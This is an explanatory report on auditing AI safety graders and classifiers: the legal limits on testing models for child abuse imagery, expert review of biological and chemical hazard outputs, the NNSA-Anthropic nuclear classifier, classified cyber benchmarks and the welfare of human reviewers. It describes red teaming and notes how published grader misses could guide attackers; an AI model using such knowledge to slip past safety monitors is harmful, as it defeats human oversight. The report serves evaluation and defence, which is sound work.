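Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Washington object to a safe harbor because they think large technology companies "ought to be punished, not helped". She replies that tens of millions of people use these companies' models every day, so the public benefits when the models are safer, and that generating CSAM is unlikely to be a profitable business. The objection would be stronger against a law that also blocked lawsuits by victims depicted in images that a released model had produced. Immunity that covers only testing does not excuse a company for releasing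 a model that fails the test.

Child-safety campaigners have a different complaint, that permission doesn't make unwilling companies test their models. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the UK proposal but said that testing "cannot be optional", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. She wanted AI developers to be legally required to use the new defense. Pixel Envy raises a similar doubt about xAI, which markets Grok as "unfiltered" and may not want to make it much safer.

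Baroness Kidron and three other members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* that would have made online services, including those based on large language models, assess the risk that people could use them to create child sexual abuse images. Services regulated under the UK's online safety law would have had to report any such risk to Ofcom within two working days, and to agree on steps to reduce it. The final Act's provisions on image generators do not include this clause. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of Parliament asked about compulsory testing, and the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment.

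The campaigners are right that permission alone will not make a company test its model if it prefers not to know the results. But a duty to generate test images would force companies to commit crimes unless the government exempted them first. A duty to assess risk, like Kidron's, could start sooner because a company can base its assessment on lawful evidence. That evidence would not show how often the grader makes mistakes on illegal images, because measuring that still requires someone to look at some of them.

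### What permission would change for an audit

The proposals differ in how much of an audit they would make lawful, as the table shows. The first row applies if ministers make the regulations.

| Route | Who could look | How many images | Keeping and rereading them | Audits of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing defense | Anyone a minister authorizes | No limit in the Act, but conditions could set one | Possible if the regulations allow it | Unclear |
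| Federal safe harbor | Company employees and contractors, in Pfefferkorn's version | Congress would decide | Congress would decide | Only if Congress included them |
| Justice Department letter | Anyone the letter covers | The department would decide | Existing storage rules would still apply | Only if the letter included them |
| State exception | Anyone the state exempts | Federal limits would still apply | Federal limits would still apply | Federal limits would still apply |

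The number of images matters because a handful reveals almost nothing about a grader. Suppose a tester runs *n* illegal images through a grader and it catches all of them. The rule of three gives an upper limit for the miss rate, but it does not work for very small samples. The exact limit, *m*, at 95% confidence is:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

US law offers a defense to a possession charge for at most two images, and with a sample that small, the grader's miss rate could still be as high as 78%. With 300 images, it could be no higher than about 1%. An authorized team could generate 300 images in a controlled test and have several people label each one. The result would measure how well the grader detects illegal material, but only for images like those in the test.

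Keeping the images would let the team run each new version of the grader on the same set, and let another reviewer check any label that looked wrong. The earlier version of the UK power expressly mentioned retaining information, but section 111 does not. Ministers can probably still allow the team to keep images, because possession is among the listed offenses and the defense can extend to activities connected with a test. They may prefer quick deletion to reduce the risk of a leak. The team would then have to generate new images for each version, and could not be sure whether a change in the score came from the grader or the images.

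It is harder to tell whether the UK defense could cover an audit of real use. An illegal image in the sample would show that people can use the service to create such images, and the Act lets testers check for this. Graders are safeguards, and the government also wanted developers to be able to test continuously and check whether their safeguards work.

However, the Act refers to testing *whether* a technology can create prohibited material, while an audit measures *how often* a grader misses it. A single illegal image would show that the technology can create such material, so a prosecutor could argue that reviewing the other 2,999 images in a sample of 3,000 served a different purpose. The phrase "in connection with" could be read more broadly, but a cautious auditor would want the authorization to mention samples of real use explicitly. Even then, the defense would probably not cover an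 audit of a grader that only checks pictures users upload, since neither the grader nor the upload service creates images.

An American safe harbor limited to red teaming would not cover real use, so the existing reporting and storage rules would still apply to a user's illegal image that turned up in a sample. Congress would have to change those rules as well before a second reviewer could check the first reviewer's label.

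## Who is able and allowed to judge biological and chemical hazard content

In the United States, a reviewer who opens a chatbot's answer about a pathogen or a nerve agent usually commits no crime, unlike one who opens an illegal image. Judging whether the answer is hazardous is harder, because it takes expertise and sometimes also permission to see the deciding facts, some of which are government secrets.

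Most biology and chemistry answers need review by an expert, but not one with a security clearance, which is a government's authorization to see classified information. Expertise and clearance are easy to merge into a search for "cleared experts", although a developer can hire experts itself and only a government can grant clearance.

### Why a lay reader is not enough

A lay reader cannot tell a laboratory procedure that would work from one with a mistake that would ruin the result. Such a reader may also flag a lurid answer that contains nothing beyond an encyclopedia entry, and pass a dry one that supplies the single detail an attacker lacked. In an audit of passed outputs, nearly all the biology answers will be harmless, but an expert must still read them to confirm this. Non-experts can remove answers that are plainly about something else, at the risk of discarding one that matters.

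Experts also find this hard. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54% on a short-answer version of *ProtocolQA*, a test of finding errors in biological protocols. On another test, built from images of laboratory situations, experts averaged 22%. Test writers look for difficult questions, so experts probably do better on ordinary chatbot answers. Still, one scientist's judgment is a weak reference label. An expert who overlooks an error may label a useless output harmful, and one who doesn't recognize an unusual but workable method may label a harmful output useless.

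Reviewers may also be unable to tell from the text alone whether it is hazardous. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, point out that the same biological information can have good and bad uses, and that an unskilled attacker may ask exactly what an innocent beginner would ask. They also note that much of planning an attack, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection, isn't biology. A microbiologist may be no better than anyone else at judging answers about those tasks.

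As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, no one involved in writing such tests has ever developed, planned or carried out a biological attack. Experts therefore have to reason from past cases, and a determined attacker may find a route they never considered. A model might also fail three-quarters of a test's questions but answer the quarter that together give fairly complete instructions for one task. An auditor who reads randomly drawn outputs one at a time could approve each of those answers.

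### Which laws restrict the reading

Ordinary US secrecy rules seldom apply to a model's output. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A chatbot's answer about a pathogen is not classified just because it is dangerous, and a biologist without a security clearance can lawfully read it. A problem arises when an answer happens to match a government secret, because the biologist cannot know that it does, and a cleared expert who recognizes the match cannot confirm it to the company without revealing the secret.

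Nuclear weapons fall under a broader rule, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on their design, manufacture or use, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On its face, the Act would cover a weapon design that a model worked out from public physics. It is unsettled how far the government can enforce the Act against private people's own work, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine. US law has no equivalent rule for biology or chemistry.

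Export-control law may apply to some outputs, depending on who reads them. US rules cover technology for developing or producing certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and showing it to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export. Published information is exempt, so the rules probably don't cover an answer assembled from journal articles. They might cover an answer with unpublished details or a new method that the model devised. In that case, a company would need to know its experts' nationalities as well as their qualifications.

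In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further by applying export controls to whole models. Fortune (2026) reported that the department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said the directive did not specify the national security concerns. The department had lifted the controls by July 1, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

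This order restricted access to the models, not to particular texts. A foreign expert could not have run a new test, but it is unclear whether they could still have read stored outputs. A testing team that relies on foreign scientists could therefore lose them suddenly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of people who use AI models.

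Terrorism law differs between countries. In the United States, section 842(p) of title 18 bans teaching people to make a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing instructions, only if the person intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. A reviewer who labels an output has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess a record of information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A stored model output could count as such a record. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and the Act's examples include journalism, academic research and not knowing what the record contained. Safety testing by a company is not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive. A British audit team would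 want legal advice before collecting the most harmful outputs.

### How an expert review works

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert review from start to finish. The researchers tested an unnamed open-source model with 1,010 prompts about bacterial weapons, in several versions. Staff then removed refusals and nonsensical replies, leaving 942 answers for experts to read.

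**Recruiting and vetting.** The team chose 15 experts, some with PhD-level training in microbiology or a related science and others with knowledge of biodefense or the covert operations of terrorists and states. The mix matters because no single specialty covers every part of an attack. A developer recruiting such experts would also have to check them for financial ties to the company and decide whom it trusts to read hundreds of potentially dangerous answers.

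The experts worked online, whenever it suited them. This makes recruiting easier but gives the organizers less control over copies than a locked room would. To reduce the danger in other ways, the team wrote no answer key, withheld the model's name, and did not publish the 124 prompts that had drawn the most worrying answers.

Each expert rated answers on five scales: accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety, and how likely a user would be to accept the answer and stop looking. Separate scales let an expert record that an answer is correct but too vague to use. This was common, since answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness. They averaged 3.4 on the safety scale, where 10 is the most dangerous.

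An audit needs a yes-or-no label, so someone has to choose a cutoff. The table shows what share of answers reached the team's lower and higher cutoffs under different rules.

| Rule for calling an answer harmful | Scores of 6 or more | Scores of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score alone | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Either safety, or accuracy and completeness together | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Safety, accuracy and completeness all together | 10.0% | 1.0% |

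Depending on the rule used, the same expert readings give either about 9 harmful answers out of 942 or nearly 450. A developer that chose its rule after seeing the scores could report almost any elusion rate.

Software divided the answers into random batches so that several people rated each answer independently and nobody rated the same one twice. Each expert received roughly 200 to 400 answers, so each answer was read about three to six times. Experts complained that longer answers were hard to read in the rating tools, a small problem that could matter if a dangerous detail appears deep in a long one.

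To settle disagreements over scores, the team took the median score for each answer on each scale, threw out any score that differed from it by more than a quarter of the scale, and recalculated the median. This changed the medians by less than 2%, so it hardly affected the model's overall grade.

The same rule could do more damage in an audit. If four experts score an answer 2, 2, 3 and 8 for safety, the median is 2.5 and the rule deletes the 8. But the expert who gave it may be the only one who recognized the danger. An audit is meant to find rare misses, so the experts should discuss a lone high score before discarding it. Ackerman and colleagues mention a Delphi process, in which experts revise their scores over several rounds, as an alternative that takes more time and money.

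They did not report the experts' cost or hours, only that the review was slower than scoring multiple-choice tests but took far fewer resources than red teaming. The expense is one reason for interest in automated graders, which RAND, a research institute, has studied.

### How well experts agree

Ackerman and colleagues did not report how closely their 15 experts agreed, but other evaluations have. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 responses for harm and 50 transcripts from a test of defensive work, without seeing the model's name or the AI judge's score. The experts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 for harm and 0.91 for defense. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items.

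One of the three was nevertheless consistently stricter, with an average harm score of 36 out of 100, compared with 44 and 46 for the other two. The gap was wider on the defense items. If an audit counted any score above 40 as harmful, its result could depend noticeably on which expert did the scoring. *FUSE* also points out that an AI judge cannot match the experts' consensus more closely than the experts match each other.

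*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal restricted biomedical information, had two annotators label 250 responses on a four-level scale. They settled their disagreements afterwards. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.93. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

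Biologists do not always agree so well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had experts answer multiple-choice questions about 24 research papers on microbes and cancer. Their agreement, measured with a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.34, compared with 0.82 for *FUSE*'s harm scores. Only three experts answered each question, so one different answer could lower alpha sharply, and judging evidence in a paper is a different task from judging danger. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people with the right degrees will give the same answer.

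High agreement on a test set may also fail to carry over to an audit. *BioDisclose* deliberately drew its 250 responses from all four levels of predicted disclosure, whereas almost everything in an audit sample is harmless. Suppose two experts read 1,000 passed outputs and each flags ten, with five in common. They agree on 99% of the outputs, but chance alone would give 98.02%, so kappa is only about 0.49. The audit's result also depends heavily on how many experts must flag an output, with an elusion rate of 0.5% if both must and 1.5% if one is enough.

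### What developers should disclose about grading

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists the details developers should publish that would reveal such problems. It gives half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the whole criterion. The table covers the criteria on human grading and on checking automated graders.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
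|---|---|---|
| Who the graders were | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Also how many there were and how the developer recruited them |
| How they worked | Content of the instructions, and whether grading was blind | Also how many people graded each item, and how they settled disagreements |
| How well they agreed | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a description of the disagreements if none fits |
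| Whether anyone checked an automated grader | Whether the check used human experts, another automated grader or nothing, with the experts' number and qualifications | Also the level of agreement, and whether the check covered the whole test or part of it |

A developer that did not check its automated grader can still earn full credit on the last row by briefly explaining why it didn't, because STREAM scores the reporting of an evaluation rather than its quality. A flawed test can receive full marks if the report gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

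The reasons McCaslin and colleagues give for these details apply equally to an audit. A small panel can reflect one person's bias, and graders with too little time may give superficial answers. Majority voting can suppress a justified dissent, while a single decision-maker can have too much influence. The bacterial weapons pilot reported its process well by these criteria but omitted the agreement statistic.

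The standard's first version covers benchmarks, not red teaming or audits of real use. An audit report would also need to state how the auditor drew the sample and how many outputs passed without an expert reading them.

### What the US nuclear agency and Anthropic could not show each other

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has experts who are allowed to know nuclear weapons secrets. In April 2024 it began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The company did not publish the findings because of their sensitivity.

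Red teaming inside a secure facility showed the government what the model could do, but Anthropic also wanted to detect dangerous conversations among its ordinary users. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it could not show the real conversations to the NNSA experts who knew which details were dangerous. Those experts could not tell Anthropic everything to look for, because some of their knowledge was classified.

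The two sides got around this in several steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic built a classifier from the list.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate a set of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
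4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts, and the NNSA checked whether its labels were right.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 in total, the classifier missed about 11 of 219 concerning prompts and passed all 81 harmless ones. With only 81 harmless prompts, the rule of three implies that the false alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, even on harmless prompts just like those in the test.

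Anthropic deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some real conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice.

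That evidence mostly concerns flagged conversations. The miss rate of about 5% comes from artificial prompts modeled on the NNSA's examples, and a real user's unexpected approach might be harder to catch. Anthropic's account does not include an audit of real conversations that the classifier passed, so it gives no elusion rate. Such an audit would need someone with permission to see both the secrets and the users' data. Either NNSA staff would have to read private conversations, or Anthropic would need cleared staff and a secure place for them to work.

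The arrangement would only partly work for biology and chemistry. A government could write a similar list of warning signs for pathogens or toxic chemicals. But much of the relevant knowledge is in ordinary scientific literature, so a developer can check most of its grader's decisions with experts who lack security clearances, without waiting for an agency.

### Classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities

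The US government has since formalized secret testing of AI models, though not for biology or chemistry. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

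The process measures what a model can do, so it would not show how often a grader misses harmful outputs, even within its own field. It matters here because classified testing in other fields is likely to follow the same pattern, and because it has already caused a dispute about secrecy.

The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unclear points, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

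### The dispute over secrecy

Critics of heavy secrecy argue that outsiders cannot check the verdicts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the cyber standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts cannot catch mistakes. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted a public answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports that federal agencies also faced a lawsuit by early September.

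Companies' own secrecy draws the same complaint. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the system card's strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods.

Detailed findings can spread the hazard. A published list of the questions a grader misses would show an attacker what to ask. Campus Technology acknowledges that detailed cyber benchmarks could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. Even a short summary can be risky. The bacterial weapons team withheld its model's name because the model seldom refused, and naming it would have shown people which model to use.

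This is a good reason to hide prompts, answers and sometimes the name of a model, but not how many experts read how many outputs, what cutoff they used or how often they disagreed, because those details don't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic and the NNSA published the classifier's detection rate without revealing the warning signs it uses. Publishing an overall miss rate might encourage some attackers to keep trying, but users and regulators need it to judge whether the safeguard works.

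For the details that must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the developer's published report. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants federally funded research centers to assess models in the cyber tests before the agencies decide. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time, and the public would still have to trust the assessor. But an assessor that did not write the standard and has no stake in the result is more likely to report that the experts got something wrong.

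## Harm to people who read disturbing material, and measures to protect them

Reading disturbing material can harm reviewers even when they are legally allowed to read it and qualified to judge it. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who check posts on social media and other online services and remove those that break the rules. Many moderators report symptoms of depression or trauma, but researchers do not know how much of this the work causes.

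Much of this research concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD have intrusive memories of a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and often stay on edge. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues explain in *I've Seen Enough* (2025) that, under the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, the diagnosis can also apply to people with repeated or extreme exposure to the details of other people's trauma, including material on a screen if they see it for work. Researchers also measure secondary traumatic stress, meaning similar symptoms brought on by other people's suffering, whether or not they amount to PTSD.

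### What studies of moderators have found

As of 2021, nobody had measured how common PTSD was among content moderators, although an estimated 100,000 people were paid to do the job. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the existing research and filled the gaps with news reports and studies of comparable jobs. Police officers who investigated child abuse images and journalists who handled uncensored footage reported more symptoms the more they saw. Steiger and colleagues warn that moderators who talk to reporters may be more likely than others to be ill. Two of the review's five authors worked for TaskUs, a company that sells moderation services.

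*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies that tried to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little agreement about what such studies should measure.

*The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports on interviews with 11 moderators who saw child sexual abuse material at work. Everyday situations that resembled the material set off intrusive thoughts about it. Some moderators avoided children, and some had become cynical, anxious or detached. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are.

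Spence's team also ran an anonymous online survey of moderators, but later papers report very different figures from it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) report that 93.1% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. Gauthier and colleagues report that 53% of 167 had a clinical level of distress. Spence's own later paper, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), puts 34.6% in the moderate-to-severe range. The 53% probably reflects a lower cutoff, but the 93.1% is hard to reconcile with the other two figures.

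Even the lowest figure may be too high for moderators in general. The survey had no list of moderators to draw from, so nobody knows how many people ignored it, and people the job had traumatized may have been more willing to answer.

Spence and DeMarco reduced this problem by surveying a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators answered. On the CORE-10, a ten-question scale of psychological distress that runs from 0 to 40, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2% of students in an earlier study. The moderators' average score was 10.7, while the average in a sample of the general population was 4.7.

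Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points, so daily exposure may cause most of the harm. But the survey asked about content that the moderators themselves found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing.

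Gauthier and colleagues used more thorough measures on two groups. The first was 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The second included 19 moderators in the Seattle area and, for comparison, 26 data labelers and technical support workers of similar age, income and education. Everyone filled in questionnaires, and trained interviewers also assessed the Seattle participants.

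| Share of each group with | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | No interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | No interviews | 15.8% | 0% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
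| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the PTSD questionnaire's cutoff, but the interviewers diagnosed only one with PTSD. People can score highly on a screening questionnaire for reasons other than PTSD, so the international figure of 25.9% probably overstates the share who would receive a diagnosis. One case in 19 does not give a reliable rate either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 26%.

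The interviewers also rated the US moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's, but the scoring rule produced part of that gap. They rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma, which could include repeated exposure at work. All 19 moderators qualified, compared with one of the 26 comparison workers. The comparison group's average of 0.04 would result if that one person scored 1 and the other 25 were counted as zero. On the questionnaire, which everyone could answer, the two groups' PTSD scores did not differ significantly.

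The mood disorders are better evidence of a real difference. At the first interview, three moderators had one and none of the comparison workers did. But three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly on depression or mood disorders. More than half of the moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, and the study does not establish whether it began before they took the job.

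Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, surveyed 311 TaskUs moderators in their first three months and again after five to ten months. By the last survey, at 11 to 16 months, 131 remained. Secondary traumatic stress barely changed, averaging 21.1, 21.5 and 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose by about one point on a similar scale, and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

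All the moderators could attend the company's resilience training, and Savio and colleagues suggest that it kept them stable, but there was no control group to test this. TaskUs screens applicants for resilience before hiring them, so its moderators may cope better than most people would. The moderators who missed the last survey may also have been doing worse. Their average secondary stress at the start, calculated from the published averages, was about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who took it. All the researchers worked for TaskUs, which has a commercial interest in showing that people can do this work safely.

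All of these surveys reached people after they had started moderating, so they cannot separate harm the job caused from problems that predated it. They may also understate the harm, because moderators who became seriously ill may already have left.

Experiments can establish cause, but only for short-term effects. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) tested whether having to judge disturbing images makes viewing them more harmful. In one of its three experiments, people who made moderation decisions had fewer intrusive memories than those who did a task about the images' composition. A second experiment found no difference. In the third, negative mood rose more among people who only looked at the images. Labeling an image therefore seems to add nothing to the harm of seeing it, and reviewers would gain little from a system that made the decisions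 for them but still showed them the same images.

### What lawsuits establish

*Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, an article in the British Psychological Society's magazine *The Psychologist*, mentions that moderators with PTSD have sued both Microsoft and Facebook. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $52 million to settle the US case. Every moderator covered by the settlement could receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the work had caused the illnesses.

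According to Spence and DeMarco, a Spanish court ruled that one moderator's mental illness came from work. The ruling shows that courts can accept such a link, but it concerns one person's medical history.

In Kenya, 185 former Facebook moderators sued Meta and a local contractor. In December 2024, their lawyers filed psychiatric assessments that diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD. That is about three-quarters of the claimants, a far higher rate than any survey of working moderators has found by clinical interview. The rate can't be generalized to all moderators, because only people who believed that the job had harmed them had a reason to join the lawsuit. The assessments are evidence about the individual claimants, which a court needs to decide their claims.

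### People who test and label AI outputs

AI companies employ people to write harmful prompts, label harmful answers and check filters, and one person may do several of these jobs. *AURA* (2024), a study of these workers, warns that companies could overlook them and give them too little support, as happened in content moderation.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming carries a distinct risk because testers help create the material. A tester plays an offender, imagines what that person would want, coaxes the model into producing it, records the result and starts again. They call this "interactional labor". Unlike a moderator, who can blame the author of a racist post, a tester who spends an afternoon writing as a white supremacist may feel guilty about doing it well.

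Most of their evidence comes from other activities. American veterans who killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans who had seen similar violence. Some actors have nightmares about their characters' traumas. In a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real.

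The military studies provide little evidence about red teaming because killing someone is so different from typing a prompt. The virtual reality experiment is closer to red teaming, but it measured stress during a session, not lasting illness.

Direct evidence about red teamers is sparse and mixed, and none of it shows what share of them become ill. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which testers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness, and in which those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. Anthropic measured its red teamers' wellbeing during one project and found that they felt positive about the work, but people who volunteer for a short project may react differently from contractors who do the work for months.

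Police investigators and forensic examiners are the closest counterparts to analysts at charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, who assess reports of child abuse images. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 500 people in the US criminal justice system who see such material at work. The survey examined which parts of the job are associated with poor mental health and what might reduce the harm. It was anonymous and online, so it has the same weakness as Spence's first survey. Investigators may also see an offender caught or a child rescued, while someone who labels AI outputs rarely learns what the work achieved.

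### Whether the findings apply to reading text

Most moderators in these studies deal with images and video as well as text, and none of the studies separates the effects of text from those of images and video. A chatbot auditor reads mainly text, which is probably less distressing per item, though not harmless. In the virtual reality experiment, participants who communicated with the learner only through text showed weaker stress responses than those who could see and hear her, but stronger responses than at rest.

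According to Steiger and colleagues, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares language data for researchers, reported that some annotators had nightmares and felt overwhelmed after intensive work on ordinary news articles. This account is anecdotal, with no rate or comparison group, but it suggests that reading a lot of grim text can be distressing even when it wasn't selected for being harmful.

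Readers also form mental images of what they read. Gauthier and colleagues found that, among the international moderators who had been through a qualifying trauma, those who tended to think in vivid mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms. Such people might find a detailed written account of abuse nearly as hard to forget as a photograph, but nobody has tested this on people who read AI outputs.

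The amount of harmful material matters too, and it depends on how the auditor draws the sample. In the invented batch of 100,000 outputs used earlier to explain elusion rates, 0.4% of passed outputs and 40% of flagged ones were harmful. Someone who read 3,000 passed outputs from that batch would read about 12 harmful ones. If the auditor mixed in 300 flagged outputs, as Grossman and Cormack's method requires, the total would rise to about 132.

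An auditor sees far less harmful material than a full-time moderator. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that people who see distressing content only occasionally are much less distressed than those who see it daily, so most reviewers could probably take part in an occasional audit of text without lasting harm. Strong protection is easier to justify for red teamers, specialists who label only the worst categories, and anyone who reviews images.

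### Limits on daily exposure

An exposure limit caps how long a reviewer may work in a day, or how many harmful items they may review. Practice varies widely. Steiger and colleagues cite moderators who sorted content for nine or ten hours a day. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, the international moderators spent an average of 3.0 hours a day on potentially distressing material, and their most common answer was two hours. The US moderators averaged 4.7 hours, and their most common answer was three.

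Gauthier and colleagues think these low figures may reflect limits set by employers. But the hours are the moderators' own estimates, and they do not show whether any company had a written limit, what it was, or what happened to people who exceeded it.

Hours of exposure did not predict PTSD or depression symptoms in either group. This is weak evidence against limiting exposure, since most participants' hours fell within a narrow range. If employers already keep nearly everyone below the level at which harm rises steeply, a study of their staff will find little difference in symptoms between two hours of exposure and four. Gauthier and colleagues still recommend limiting daily exposure.

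Pendse and colleagues describe how some journalists treat war footage like radiation, tracking their own reactions to judge when they have had enough. Warning signs include drinking more, becoming tearful, missing deadlines and losing faith in the job's purpose. The comparison is a useful reminder that exposure adds up, but radiation workers have meters and legal dose limits, while nobody has established a safe dose of disturbing text or images.

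A limit on hours also suits moderation better than auditing. A reviewer could see one harmful item in a full day of reading outputs the grader passed, or a dozen in 20 minutes of reading outputs it flagged. A limit on the number of harmful items would protect reviewers more consistently, though the employer would need to count items using the reviewers' labels rather than the grader's. Any limit reduces the number of outputs a team can read.

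### Rotation and breaks

Rotation means moving people between kinds of material, or between disturbing and ordinary work, so that nobody spends months on the worst category. Spence and DeMarco recommend it, along with compulsory breaks. Pendse and colleagues suggest giving red teamers varied projects, because social workers with varied cases suffer less from compassion fatigue, a gradual loss of sympathy for others.

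None of these studies compared moderators who rotated with others who did not. Rotation is also hard to carry out. Savio and colleagues could not group moderators by the severity of what they saw, because teams assigned to milder content still sometimes saw harmful material. An auditor reviewing a random sample of real use has the same problem, so rotation works better for a test set.

What people do during breaks may also matter. In one experiment, moderators spent their breaks looking at pictures of cute animals or awe-inspiring scenes. Those with at least two years' experience reported more stress afterward, and the researchers suspected that the pictures had triggered compassion fatigue. Employers would do better to let people choose how to spend their breaks than to fill them with cheerful content.

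### The right to decline

A reviewer may be able to refuse a category of material, skip an item or leave the work altogether. The right to refuse lets someone who was abused as a child, for example, or whose friend recently died by suicide, avoid related material before symptoms appear.

Steiger and colleagues use a standard theory of work stress to explain why letting moderators stop might help. In this theory, heavy demands do more damage when workers have little control. Moderation is a clear example because of its quotas and accuracy targets. Being able to stop gives moderators back some control, even if they seldom do it. This is a reasonable prediction from research on other jobs, but none of the studies of moderators tested it.

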